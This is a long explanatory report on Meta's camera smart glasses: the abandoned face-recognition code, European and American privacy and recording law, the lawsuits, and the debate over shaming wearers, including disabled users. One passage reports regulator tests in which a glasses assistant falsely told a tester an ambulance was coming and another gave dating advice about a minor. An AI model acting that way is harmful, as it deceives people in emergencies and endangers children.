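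The plans were further along than the statement implied. On 4 June, Wired reported that code for the feature was already in the Meta AI app, which the glasses use. According to Horne's summary of the findings, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), Meta had added core components as early as January, but the feature did not appear to be switched on. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that the app is on more than fifty million phones, though far fewer people may own the glasses.

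EFF examined the app and confirmed that it contained the code. The software would turn each face in view into a list of 2,048 numbers describing its features, then compare the list with those stored in the wearer's database. Meta hadn't decided to release the software, and ordinary users had no access to it, but it worked. Another researcher added a face to the database by hand, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

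Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, told Wired that the feature was "purely exploratory" and that the company had made no final decision. Both statements could be true of a working prototype, but they are hard to reconcile with Meta sending the prototype's parts to customers' phones for five months. Meta removed the code in the app's 5 June update. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied the removal was connected to the article published the day before. The timing makes that hard to believe. EFF welcomed the removal but pointed out that Meta had refused to tell Wired whether NameTag might return, or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

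### The opposition and the benefit for blind people

Opponents had organised well before anyone found the code. On 17 March three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wrote to Zuckerberg that people do not consent to the collection of their biometric data "simply by walking down a public street". They asked how Meta would obtain express consent from each bystander, whether it would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles, and whether it would share results with law enforcement. They wanted answers by 6 April.

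The senators' question about bystanders' consent has no good answer, because the wearer would have to stop a stranger and ask her permission before the camera captured her face. The senators presumably knew this, and the question works better as an argument against the feature than as a request for information.

Two weeks later, 64 signatories, most of them civil society organisations, sent a letter to Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House and several regulators. Consumer Federation of America's *Meta Rayban Letter* (2026) warns that the feature would help stalkers, blackmailers, scammers and authoritarian governments, whether or not the people it identified used Meta's products. Some of its language is overheated, such as its prediction of a "litany of crimes". It doesn't estimate how often these harms would occur, which would be difficult to do for an unreleased product. The argument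 about stalkers doesn't need an estimate, because a stalker often has to find out who a woman is first, and the feature would identify her.

Both letters quote a damaging internal Meta memo that recommended launching during a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. Meta would have had less reason to wait until its critics were distracted if it had been confident that the public would accept the feature.

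The best argument for facial recognition is that it could help people who can't recognise faces. In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that blind people most often ask the company for a way to know who is in the room with them. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he also mentioned veterans with brain injuries, who want to know who they are talking to and how they know them. According to Bosworth, these people want to recognise those they already know and aren't asking for a central database of faces. Despite the headline, he confirmed only that Meta was considering the feature.

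This is a serious benefit, and the senators acknowledge it in their letter too. A sighted person who walks into a party can see which friends are there, and a blind guest who wants the same information isn't asking to spy on anyone. The evidence of demand comes from Meta, which wants to sell the product, but the need is easy to believe. Meta had earlier planned to introduce the feature at a conference for the blind before releasing it more widely, according to TechYes (2026). It may have sincerely wanted blind people to be the first users, or wanted to make the feature harder to criticise, or both.

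Blind people's need to recognise friends and family supports only a narrow version of facial recognition. Friends could agree in advance to let the glasses recognise them, which would be proper consent, since they would know the wearer and could say no. Having a public Instagram account has no bearing on that consent. Meta would also have to decide whether to sell the feature to everyone, because a tool that helps a blind woman find her sister would also help a controlling husband keep track of his wife's friends.

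Even a version limited to recognising friends would affect strangers, because the software must measure each face and compare it with the stored ones to find out whether there is a match. Strangers can't have agreed to this. If the glasses discarded a stranger's measurements at once and told the wearer nothing, the intrusion would be slight, and many people might accept it for the sake of helping a blind person. But Constantin reports that the code in Meta's app stored unrecognised faces on the phone. The software could then, in principle, detect that a wearer had seen the same unnamed woman on Tuesday and again on Friday, which is much of what people mean by being followed.

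Nobody had reported a launch of NameTag by early December 2026, and Meta's customers could not use either version. The company had not announced a launch date or promised to abandon the feature. Students and hobbyists had built the face recognition that did exist on the glasses.

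## What the law gives people who are filmed

A woman who finds a stranger's video of herself online has stronger rights in Europe than in the United States. In both places, most of those rights begin when the wearer publishes the video, so she can do little about one that stays on his phone. She also has to know that she was filmed, which Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, calls the "first hurdle" in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026).

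### Was the filming lawful in Europe?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people throughout the EU. This includes video that shows someone's face, so the person recording normally needs a legal ground, such as the consent of the person filmed. Another ground is "legitimate interests", which applies if the person recording has a genuine reason to use the video, the video is necessary for that reason, and the interests of the person filmed don't outweigh it.

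A wearer needs no such ground if he is acting purely as a private person. This household exemption is why parents can film a birthday party without handing the guests a privacy notice. The EU's privacy regulators say in the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, that the exemption covers a wearer who shares a video only with a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses to translate something in a private setting. It doesn't cover someone who posts the video on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes. He is then a controller under the GDPR, meaning he decides why and how to use the data, and he has to meet all of the GDPR's obligations for controllers, including telling people that he is filming them.

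The rule about publication comes from the EU's Court of Justice. In 2003 the court refused the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about other parish workers on a website. In 2019 the court also refused the exemption to Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed Latvian officers in a police station and put the video on YouTube. But it said he might qualify for the separate protection for journalism, even though he wasn't a professional journalist. A protester who publishes a video of an arrest could make the same argument.

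A man who films a stranger in the street and shows the video to nobody is a harder case. The EDPB wants the exemption read narrowly but doesn't say whether it covers him. In a 2014 judgment that the EDPB cites, the court held that František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, couldn't rely on the exemption for a security camera that also covered the public footpath outside his house. Luxembourg's data protection regulator thinks that filming passers-by in public with smart glasses is likely to bring the wearer under the GDPR, and that he would then struggle to show a valid legal ground for it.

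According to *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026), Hamburg's authority goes further and considers that wearers lose the exemption if they film bystanders or let Meta train its AI on the footage. It also sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use of the glasses in public unless Meta improves their design and default settings.

Taken literally, the argument about uninvolved people would also apply to tourists filming on their phones, whose videos nearly always include strangers. Ryneš's camera recorded the same path day and night, which is very different from a minute of holiday video. The argument about AI training is more convincing, because sending a stranger's picture to a company for the company's own purposes is hardly a household matter. It would also affect far more people, since wearers apparently can't use Meta AI without accepting that Meta may use what they send. No court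 appears to have ruled on either argument for smart glasses.

National laws can still apply when the GDPR doesn't. In Luxembourg, people have a right to control the use of their image, and the regulator says a photographer needs consent from anyone who is the main subject of a picture. It is usually enough to inform someone who is only part of the scene. Secretly recording a person in a place that isn't open to the public can be a crime in Luxembourg, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €5,000.

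### Was it lawful in the United States?

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and people may usually film whatever they can see from a public place. A wearer who films a clothed woman on a pavement without recording sound has probably not broken the law, even if she objects.

American law is stricter about recording sound than about filming. Under federal law and in most states, one participant in a conversation may record it without telling the others. A man who tries a chat-up line on a woman in New York may therefore record her answer. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for some conversations. California's penal code, for example, forbids recording a "confidential communication" unless all parties consent. The state's supreme court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that a conversation is confidential if one of the parties reasonably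 expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Massachusetts forbids most secret recording even when nobody has that expectation.

These rules can also protect people the wearer isn't talking to. If his microphones pick up a couple's quiet conversation at the next table, he may be breaking the law even in New York, because he isn't a participant. But the rules don't apply to video recorded without sound.

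Most voyeurism laws cover secretly recording someone who is naked or undressing, or secretly recording someone's intimate parts, in circumstances where that person can expect privacy. The exact wording can decide a case. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts threw out charges against a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on a Boston trolley, because the state's voyeurism law covered only people who were nude or partly nude. State legislators changed the law within days.

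A pending case from Boston Common shows that people who film in public places can still face criminal charges. In August 2026, witnesses at a children's spray pool told police that a man had been recording children with a phone and camera-equipped sunglasses. Some said he had followed a family who were changing their children behind towels. In September he was arraigned on 69 further charges related to photographing children's intimate parts, and pleaded not guilty, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. If the same man had filmed clothed adults walking past the pool, voyeurism law would probably not have applied.

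Someone filmed at work may have a civil claim. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), California's supreme court held that an employee could sue over a reporter's hidden camera even though his colleagues could see and hear him. But the office wasn't open to the public, so the reasoning might help a massage worker filmed in a private room but is less useful to a cashier in a busy shop.

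### Does Meta have to answer for it?

The EDPB agrees with Meta that wearers have duties, but disagrees that this relieves companies of their own. A wearer's household exemption doesn't extend to the maker of the glasses or the provider of an AI service. If Meta answers a wearer's question by analysing a picture that includes other people, the EDPB regards this as a typical case in which the provider is itself a controller.

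This matters most for pictures that the wearer never meant to keep. Meta's newer glasses leave the light off for these. Under the EDPB's reading, Meta has to inform the people in those pictures and can't leave it to the wearer. The EDPB suggests bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or unusual designs. Luxembourg's regulator adds that a light alone doesn't meet the duty to inform people, and that they should also be told how the company will use their data.

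Meta's position is stronger for an ordinary video that stays on the wearer's phone, because he alone decides what to do with it. If he posts it to Instagram, Meta is involved again as the platform's owner. The EDPB's statement is therefore more useful against human review and AI training than against the covert filming that made the glasses notorious.

The document also isn't legally binding. Rijo notes that its eight pages offer only "preliminary reflections" and don't name any manufacturer. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and Ireland's takes the lead on Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. This helps explain why Hamburg's authority published a 53-page report and a legal opinion instead of an order to stop selling the glasses, which would have had more effect.

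France has also mainly studied the issue and coordinated with other authorities. After its survey, CNIL announced a plan to analyse the legal and technical problems and discuss them with its European counterparts and other French public authorities. France has since joined Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain in asking for a common EU position on smart glasses, Soares reports. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that safeguards were necessary but said she was confident in the existing rules.

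Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has made its own inquiries about the glasses. The safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, told parliament that the government is considering restrictions "in certain settings" and on sales to certain users, according to a photo caption in The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*.

### Can Germany ban a disguised camera?

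A German law might apply to the glasses themselves, whatever the wearer does with them. It prohibits making, selling or possessing certain transmitting devices that look like something else or are hidden inside an everyday object. The device must also be particularly suited to, and intended for, secretly listening to people or taking their picture. Breaking the law can be a crime.

HateAid relied on it in August when it filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. It argues that selling the glasses is an offence because they can record covertly, according to Engadget's *German nonprofit files criminal complaint over Meta smart glasses privacy*. The group wants a ban on sales of one Ray-Ban Meta model, as well as rules about where people may record. Prosecutors have begun a preliminary review, which doesn't mean they agree with HateAid.

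The glasses are plainly an everyday object containing a camera, so the dispute is mainly about what they are intended for. Meta can point out that it fitted a recording light and sells the glasses for calls, music and holiday videos, but its intention may matter less than that suggests. In 2017 Germany's network regulator used an earlier version of the same law to ban My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone, although its makers presumably meant it to entertain children.

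That regulator currently considers smart glasses legal "as long as the recording function is clearly visible", according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *German Advocacy Group Lodges Criminal Complaint Over Meta AI Glasses*. HateAid should be able to use this condition to support its complaint, because Hamburg's investigators found the recording light essentially invisible outdoors. If HateAid won, people who already own the glasses could face legal trouble too, since the law also covers possession.

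Soares reports that the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November for allegedly failing to warn buyers about the privacy rules they could violate in public. It has also begun a case against Meta, whose advertising it calls misleading. Neither case would give a filmed woman any money or get a video deleted. But shops would probably sell fewer pairs if they had to tell customers that wearing the glasses outside might break the law.

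### What might a Dutch court order?

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, has advised against buying the glasses but hasn't banned them. It examined six models on sale in the Netherlands and published its advice on 19 November. Much of its new evidence concerned risks to users. In a simulated emergency, the assistant on one pair repeatedly told a tester that an ambulance was coming when nobody had called one, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). The assistant on another gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. The AP had already warned that the glasses can violate bystanders' privacy and that this is "almost always" forbidden.

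News Made Clear's *Dutch privacy watchdog advises against buying AI camera glasses* (2026) says the advice concerns general use, which leaves room for people with a particular need, such as blind users. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom thought the advice too weak. In the headline of *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), it complains that the regulator is leaving "peeping glasses" on the market despite the safety risks.

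Three organisations have asked a judge to ban the sale of the glasses, which the regulator would not do. They are the consumers' association Consumentenbond, the journalistic foundation The Firewall, and Offlimits, which campaigns against online abuse. Darroch (2026) reports in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* that Offlimits and The Firewall first wrote to Meta demanding that it withdraw the glasses, and Meta did not reply by their deadline. The Amsterdam court heard two linked cases on 26 November, one against Meta and one against EssilorLuxottica. These are summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly order temporary measures without a full trial. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

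The claimants allege that the glasses breach Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent. In The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, Eric Smit asks why anyone would hide a lens in the design except to film people without consent. Another possible reason is that many people don't want to wear an obvious gadget on their face. The hidden lens is therefore weak evidence that Meta wanted voyeurs as customers, but much better evidence that it could foresee them.

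Meta replied in court that it didn't design the glasses for secret filming and isn't responsible for misuse. *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Meta also argued that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator. This argument has some force, since the cabinet said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban, and the AP doesn't think one is the solution. A judge might well hesitate to overrule both in summary proceedings.

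Besides a halt to sales, the claimants have asked the court to order changes to glasses that people already own and to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Meta can't answer the last demand by blaming wearers for misuse, because Meta itself does the training. A court could also grant that demand without halting sales.

According to The Firewall, Meta told the court that nobody can use the glasses for facial recognition, which the foundation disputes. Students and hobbyists have used them for this with their own software, so Meta's claim could be true only of the glasses as sold.

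### What are the American cases about?

Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed the main American case, a class action against Meta and Luxottica of America, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. They allege that the companies advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that footage went to workers in Kenya. In *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, Gioino (2026) quotes the privacy lawyer Brian Hall, who thought Meta's liability was uncertain because its terms do mention manual review.

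The plaintiffs added bystanders to the case on 31 August. Meta's terms matter less for bystanders, who never accepted them. The amended complaint alleges that even someone who agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to the "mass amalgamation" of data that takes place in AI mode. That argument applies whether or not the person noticed the glasses' recording light.

Bystanders will still have a harder case to bring than buyers. A buyer can say that a false promise persuaded her to spend money. Someone who bought nothing needs another kind of claim, such as invasion of privacy, and may have to show that a wearer recorded her and that the picture reached Meta. Hall told Gioino that American privacy laws are "not designed to protect those people". *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports Meta's statement that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them, and no court has found them to be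 true.

In a separate suit, more than 70 people allege that Meta exposed their intimate images and videos to workers labelling data for AI (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*).

Senators Wyden and Markey, who had written to Meta about facial recognition in March, took up the same complaint in a new letter in late October. They call the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of wearers and bystanders. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes their claim that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before its first glasses came out in 2021. If that is right, Meta would struggle to call covert filming an unforeseen misuse.

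The two senators asked whether Meta had specifically assessed the risk of voyeurism, which images it uses to train AI, and whether people can have data about them deleted. A bystander would benefit most from the answer about deletion, because she can't use the settings in the wearer's app. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that the senators gave Meta until 25 November to reply. No reply appears to have been made public by early December. The letter isn't a subpoena, so Meta could ignore it without breaking the law.

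### Can she keep her picture out of AI training?

In the EU, a person who has been filmed can ask Meta what information it holds about them, demand its deletion in many circumstances, and object to its use. If Meta relies on legitimate interests, article 21 of the GDPR lets them object for reasons related to their own situation. Meta must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh theirs.

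The EDPB doubts that companies can justify training AI on bystanders' data, because it considers consent difficult to obtain and says legitimate interests would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate". Courts may be more lenient, at least about material that people have posted publicly. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting in summary proceedings that the company had a legitimate interest. Unlike bystanders, though, people who post there have chosen to use Meta's services.

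EU governments now want to make Meta's legal position more secure. The European Commission had proposed expressly recognising legitimate interests as a ground for AI training, while giving people an unconditional right to object. On 21 October, the Council, which represents the governments, agreed a position that keeps the legitimate interests ground but replaces the unconditional right with a reference to article 21. Under the Council's version, the woman would have to give reasons for objecting, and Meta could try to show that its own reasons were stronger.

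Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb told Soares that the Council's text would allow companies to continue training "without obstacles". That is slightly overstated, because companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. The unconditional right to object is also only a proposal, and people who object to AI training today have to use article 21. The Council would therefore leave people's right to object roughly as it is, while making Meta's AI training easier to defend. The European Parliament still has to agree before any of this becomes law.

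All of these rights are hard to use. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training". To find one unnamed woman among millions of pictures, Meta might have to search for her face, which would be a new intrusion. If it has blurred her face, it may not be able to find her at all. Even if Meta finds and deletes the picture, that doesn't undo any training already done on it.

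### A beach clip in Amsterdam

Suppose a man wearing the glasses films a woman at a city beach in Amsterdam while asking for her number. She says no. A week later, a friend sends her the clip, which the man has posted on a public Instagram account under a false name.

A woman filmed with smart glasses can demand that the man who posted the clip delete it. Because he posted it publicly, the household exemption no longer applies and he needs a legal ground, and he doesn't have her consent. In September, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned that wearers usually may not simply share such images, even of people who come into view by chance (Nieuws.nl, *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril*, 2026). She has to show that she is recognisable and that the account is his, but she doesn't have to prove that he hid the camera. He has to justify the publication. Under Dutch copyright law,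 she can also oppose the publication of her portrait if she has a reasonable interest, and most judges would surely accept that being mocked by strangers gives her one.

If he ignores her, she can complain to the AP, which is free but may take a long time, or ask a civil judge for an urgent order. The false name makes both harder. A Dutch court can make a platform disclose who is behind an account if she shows that the post is probably unlawful and that she has a real interest in knowing. To get compensation, she would also need to prove that the video harmed her. Distress can count, but the breach of the rules alone isn't enough.

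Reporting the video to Instagram is probably the quickest route. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Instagram must let her report illegal content, give her a decision and let her challenge it. Her report should include the link and explain that she is recognisable and never agreed to publication. Offlimits, which runs a helpline, says people filmed with the glasses are already contacting it.

The police may be less able to help. The Dutch offence of secretly filming in a public place applies to a camera installed for that purpose, which fits a camera in a café ceiling better than one in a man's glasses. Her case would be stronger if he had filmed her in a changing room.

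To keep the clip out of AI training, she has to deal with Meta. She can object and give Meta the link, date and place, but the clip doesn't show that the glasses sent anything to Meta AI, because an ordinary video goes to the wearer's phone. Posting the clip may have done more to expose it to training, because Meta has used public posts by adults in the EU to train AI since 2025. If the Amsterdam court grants the claimants' demand about training, she may benefit without having to prove that Meta used her picture.

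### The same clip in California

A woman filmed on a public beach in California can ask the man filming her to delete the clip, but he doesn't need her consent just to film her or post the footage. Voyeurism law is unlikely to apply if she is wearing a bikini. A claim for invasion of privacy would probably fail too, because anyone on the beach could see her.

She has a better chance with the audio. If he recorded their conversation without her agreement, she can sue under the state's recording law for $5,000 or three times her actual losses, whichever is greater. She has to prove that she reasonably expected nobody to be overhearing or recording them. That would be difficult if people were sitting on the next towel, but easier if the two were alone at the far end of the beach. He might argue that she saw the recording light and kept talking.

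If he used the clip to sell a dating course, she could also sue him for using her likeness in advertising without permission. She would have to connect the clip to the sale of the course, and a video that only attracted followers might not be enough. As in Amsterdam, she first needs his name. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order Instagram to identify him, but the court will require some evidence for her claim before it issues the order.

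She has little legal recourse against Instagram itself, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Another federal law, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but a clip of a clothed woman refusing to give her number isn't an intimate image. She can report the clip under Instagram's harassment rules, and Meta will decide whether he broke them.

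California residents can also ask large companies to delete personal information collected from them, even if they aren't customers. It isn't clear whether that includes a picture taken with somebody else's glasses. If the class action succeeds for bystanders, someone who was filmed might also have a claim against Meta, but a clip on Instagram wouldn't be enough to prove it. They would need evidence that the wearer was using Meta AI when the camera captured them, and the records that could show this belong to the wearer and Meta.

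## Whether it is fair to shame people who wear the glasses

The law does little for a woman filmed by a stranger until he posts the video, so some critics want to make people ashamed to wear the glasses at all. This stigma would lead others to expect bad conduct from any wearer before he has done anything.

People can use the name "pervert glasses" to accuse the design, Meta or the wearer, and each accusation needs different evidence. Hamburg's tests of the recording light are evidence against the design, and Meta's statements about who sees the footage are evidence against Meta, but neither is evidence of how a particular wearer behaves. Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who uses the glasses because of a disability, complains in Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026) that the name "collapses the distinction" between an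 abusive wearer, an inadequate product and everyone who uses it.

### The case for shaming wearers

Critics can reply that bystanders have no way of making that distinction either. A man listening to a podcast looks just like a man who is filming, and a woman may not find out which he is doing until he has already filmed her. According to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), Liz Hunter, the technology founder who created the campaign Stop Smart Glasses, told The Irish Times that the wearer chooses to put a camera on their face and everyone else has to live with that choice. On this view, the wearer wrongs the people around him even if he never films them, because he leaves them to wonder whether he is filming.

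Disapproval is also quicker than the law. British ministers have given no timetable for the restrictions they are considering, according to the Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dems call for Govt to restrict the sale of Smart Glasses*. A dirty look takes little effort and may put someone off buying a pair. Meta is also in a poor position to object to shaming, which is one way for the public to give its opinion. Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*, reports that Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, suggested that public opinion would decide what privacy people can expect around smart glasses.

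Suspecting every wearer is a problem because there are so many of them. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, and nobody knows how many of the owners secretly film strangers. If one in a thousand does, that would be 7,000 people, easily enough to supply Instagram with pickup videos, but someone who insulted wearers at random would insult 999 harmless people for every one who secretly films. The harmless wearers can't clear themselves by saying they aren't filming, because a man making a pickup video would say the same.

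A small risk of serious harm can still justify precautions. A woman who turns away from a man in Ray-Bans, or asks him to take them off, does him little harm if she is wrong about him. But calling him a predator in front of a full carriage is an accusation, and on these figures it would nearly always be false. Defenders of shaming can answer that precautions leave all the work to women, who must watch for cameras all day when he could have worn other glasses. That is a good reason for him to take them off when asked, and to leave them at home if he is going to a beach or a playground, but it doesn't justify treating him as though he had already filmed someone.

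### What wearers changed

Disapproval can change people's habits without anyone confronting them, as Engadget found when it interviewed five creators, photographers and other enthusiasts in July. Danielle, the Florida travel host who gave up her glasses, said she wouldn't feel comfortable around another wearer, so she couldn't expect people to feel comfortable around her. Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, got a pair from his girlfriend but hasn't used them outside his home, mainly because he fears people will call him a creep. Martino Wong, who uses his mostly for phone calls and product videos, sometimes folds them and hangs them on his shirt in crowded places to show he isn't using them.

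Will Kujawa, the video producer whose commenters called wearers predators, might still buy a pair for his shoots, but he would carry ordinary prescription glasses as a backup. Only Jeremy, a professional photographer, still uses his as he did before, for music and family videos. He has turned off cloud uploads and chosen the strictest privacy settings he can find.

None of the five people interviewed had met with hostility in person, but strangers could have confronted only three of them about the glasses. Kujawa didn't own a pair, Eisenbarth hadn't worn his outside, and one of the other three had given up wearing them. Five interviews are also too few to show how many owners have changed their habits.

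The five wearers' accounts suggest that the easiest wearers to shame are those who care what strangers think. All five believed they had used the glasses responsibly, and those who held back did so because they cared what strangers thought. A man whose followers enjoy watching women reject him has much less reason to care. If one wearer in a thousand secretly films women, and shame persuades half of the others to stop wearing the glasses, he still films as many women as before, and his share of the remaining wearers roughly doubles.

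Defenders of shaming can reasonably reply that someone who uses the glasses to film people secretly will stand out more if fewer harmless people wear them. Falling sales might also force Meta to change the design, even if that person never feels ashamed. Engadget thought a sustained backlash could damage sales, and in the week of its article Meta announced the update meant to stop people filming with a broken recording light. But people can put that pressure on Meta by criticising the company and refusing to buy from it, without insulting anyone who already owns a pair.

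The parent who wrongly accused The Economist's correspondent of filming a play had good reason to be suspicious. There were children on stage, and he had a camera on his face. He couldn't easily have proved his innocence, because the Ray-Bans look the same when their battery is flat. But asking him whether he was filming would have protected the children as well as accusing him did. Even gadget reviewers are nervous. TechRadar's *Smart glasses need to get their act together* (2026) calls a new pair its writer's favourite technology of the year so far, but adds, "I'm scared to wear them".

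The Bluesky posts about punching wearers go well beyond shaming, though they may be mostly bluster. Many people remember strangers punching Google Glass wearers, but Novak (2026), in *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, could not find a single proper case. People who support shaming can reject violence without weakening their argument, since the fact that disapproval is quick and easy doesn't justify assaulting someone based on a guess. Threats can frighten wearers into staying at home even if nobody carries them out, and blind wearers would be unable to see an attack coming.

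### Blind and other disabled wearers

Blind people may use the camera many times a day with no interest in filming strangers. In *My Experience as a Blind User of the Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses*, Andrews says he uses his to read brochures and street signs and to identify parked vehicles when nobody is around to help. *6 ways Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses can help*, from Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People, also lists groceries, letters, TV listings and recipes. Carol Peers, a partially sighted woman in Greater Manchester, had begun to struggle with bus numbers. OT's *Independent practice helps partially sighted woman regain confidence using smart eyewear* (2026) reports that the glasses helped her manage daily life again. Gokul, who has been blind since birth, describes in *Meta Ray-Ban Display and Neural Band* (2026) wearing Meta's display model daily for several weeks, even though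 its main new feature is a screen.

The glasses also help people with other disabilities. Hughes has severe muscular dystrophy and can't pick up a phone or point its camera. In July he asked his glasses to video-call a friend and showed her around London without touching anything. The glasses have also let him become the family photographer. He recorded the moment himself when his elderly parents walked into his living room after more than three years apart during the pandemic.

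These wearers also have reasons to distrust the product. Christiane Möller, a blind lawyer at Germany's federation of blind and partially sighted people, doesn't own a pair, which she calls a personal decision. In *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* (Köver, 2026), she says the glasses can guide someone to a particular staircase in a square, but she wouldn't use them to read a newspaper because AI systems interpret and rearrange a text instead of simply reading it out. If she used them to read a letter from the bank, she would want to know whether anyone else was reading it. She calls it a "total dilemma" that blind people may have to give up privacy to take part in everyday life. Human review is therefore a bigger problem for a blind wearer who has the assistant read her letters than for someone who only films bike rides.

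The name "pervert glasses" has given some of them another worry. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, says most of the people who buy the glasses from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. According to SmarterArticles, he wrote to the Guardian in August that a week of coverage using the name had left his patients anxious that strangers would assume the worst of them. Hughes warns that stigma "can become a ban of its own". In his example, a blind person in a supermarket may be asking the glasses to identify a product while another shopper thinks she is on camera. He doesn't dismiss that shopper's fear, and he wants the glasses to have a clear outward-facing light, a sound where appropriate, and no facial recognition of strangers.

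Many of the most favourable accounts come from people with an interest in the product. Brassington sells the glasses, and the story about Peers comes from the practice that helped her use them. The American Council of the Blind's *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* discloses that a Meta grant supports the council's demonstrations and training. Meta has also announced plans to donate 15,000 pairs to visually impaired people in Ireland. The benefits are still easy to believe, because blind people without such ties describe the same ones. Möller, whose federation has tested the glasses and who expects no favours from Meta, says they can greatly increase independence.

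Ariana Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks Meta is exploiting these customers. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (2026), she calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" for facial recognition and quotes the American Foundation for the Blind's description of the glasses as "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". She adds that disabled people are disproportionately likely to experience stalking and violence from partners, so they have more to fear from other people's glasses. These are criticisms of Meta, and a man who needs the glasses to read the number on a bus isn't responsible for the company's motives and benefits from the glasses regardless of them.

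### Could critics make an exception?

Most critics would presumably leave blind people alone if they recognised them, which is easy when someone carries a white cane. But another of Brassington's customers can barely read and uses the glasses for letters and medicine packets, and a stranger couldn't tell that by looking at him. To escape suspicion, he would have to explain to strangers that he struggles to read.

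Stop Smart Glasses suggests "Identifiable Wearable Assistive Technology", meaning devices that others can recognise as disability aids. Bystanders would then know why someone had a camera, but the wearer would lose the ordinary look of Ray-Bans. According to a student analysis from the Pratt Institute (2026), that look spares disabled people the stigma that visible aids can bring. Some blind people might gladly accept a visible marking if it stopped the dirty looks, but others would be exchanging one stigma for another, so blind people should decide for themselves whether to use one.

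The Liberal Democrats, a British opposition party, want to go further and allow only blind and partially sighted people to buy camera glasses. Buyers would need a Certificate of Vision Impairment or an assessment by a low vision professional in the National Health Service. This would leave out Hughes and the man who can't read. The government's idea of restricting sales "to certain users" is vaguer, since it could mean either that only those users may buy the glasses or that those users may not buy them. *Mixed messages on smart glasses* (Black, 2026) quotes the safeguarding minister as also calling the glasses a "gamechanger" for visually impaired people.

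Selling only to blind people could also make the glasses more expensive. Meta's glasses started at $299 in January, according to AFP figures carried by Philstar (2026). Agiga planned to charge $599 plus a subscription for glasses designed for blind people, and Envision charged $699 with a year of its software included. Envision's chief executive, Karthik Mahadevan, said that "you cannot be both affordable and only serving a niche". If critics shamed everyone else out of buying Meta's glasses, those could become more expensive for blind customers too. A health service or charity could cover the difference, but it would have to agree to do so before the cheaper pairs disappeared.

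### When a ban conflicts with disability law

*Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) reports bans in courts, schools and theatres, among other places. In Britain, a venue that bans the glasses for everyone may be breaking the Equality Act 2010. The act requires anyone who provides a service to the public to make reasonable adjustments so that disabled people don't face a substantial disadvantage. RNIB gives a guide dog as an example of a reasonable adjustment, so a café that doesn't allow dogs would normally have to let one in. A pub that bans smart glasses might similarly have to let a blind customer use hers to read the menu.

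SmarterArticles reports that in October, RNIB and the charity Guide Dogs urged venues to treat the glasses as a reasonable adjustment. It found no evidence that the venues that banned them in August had consulted a disability organisation first. Employers have a similar duty to their staff. Stephenson Harwood warns that a blanket workplace ban "could conceivably" amount to a failure to make reasonable adjustments, and so expose an employer to a discrimination claim.

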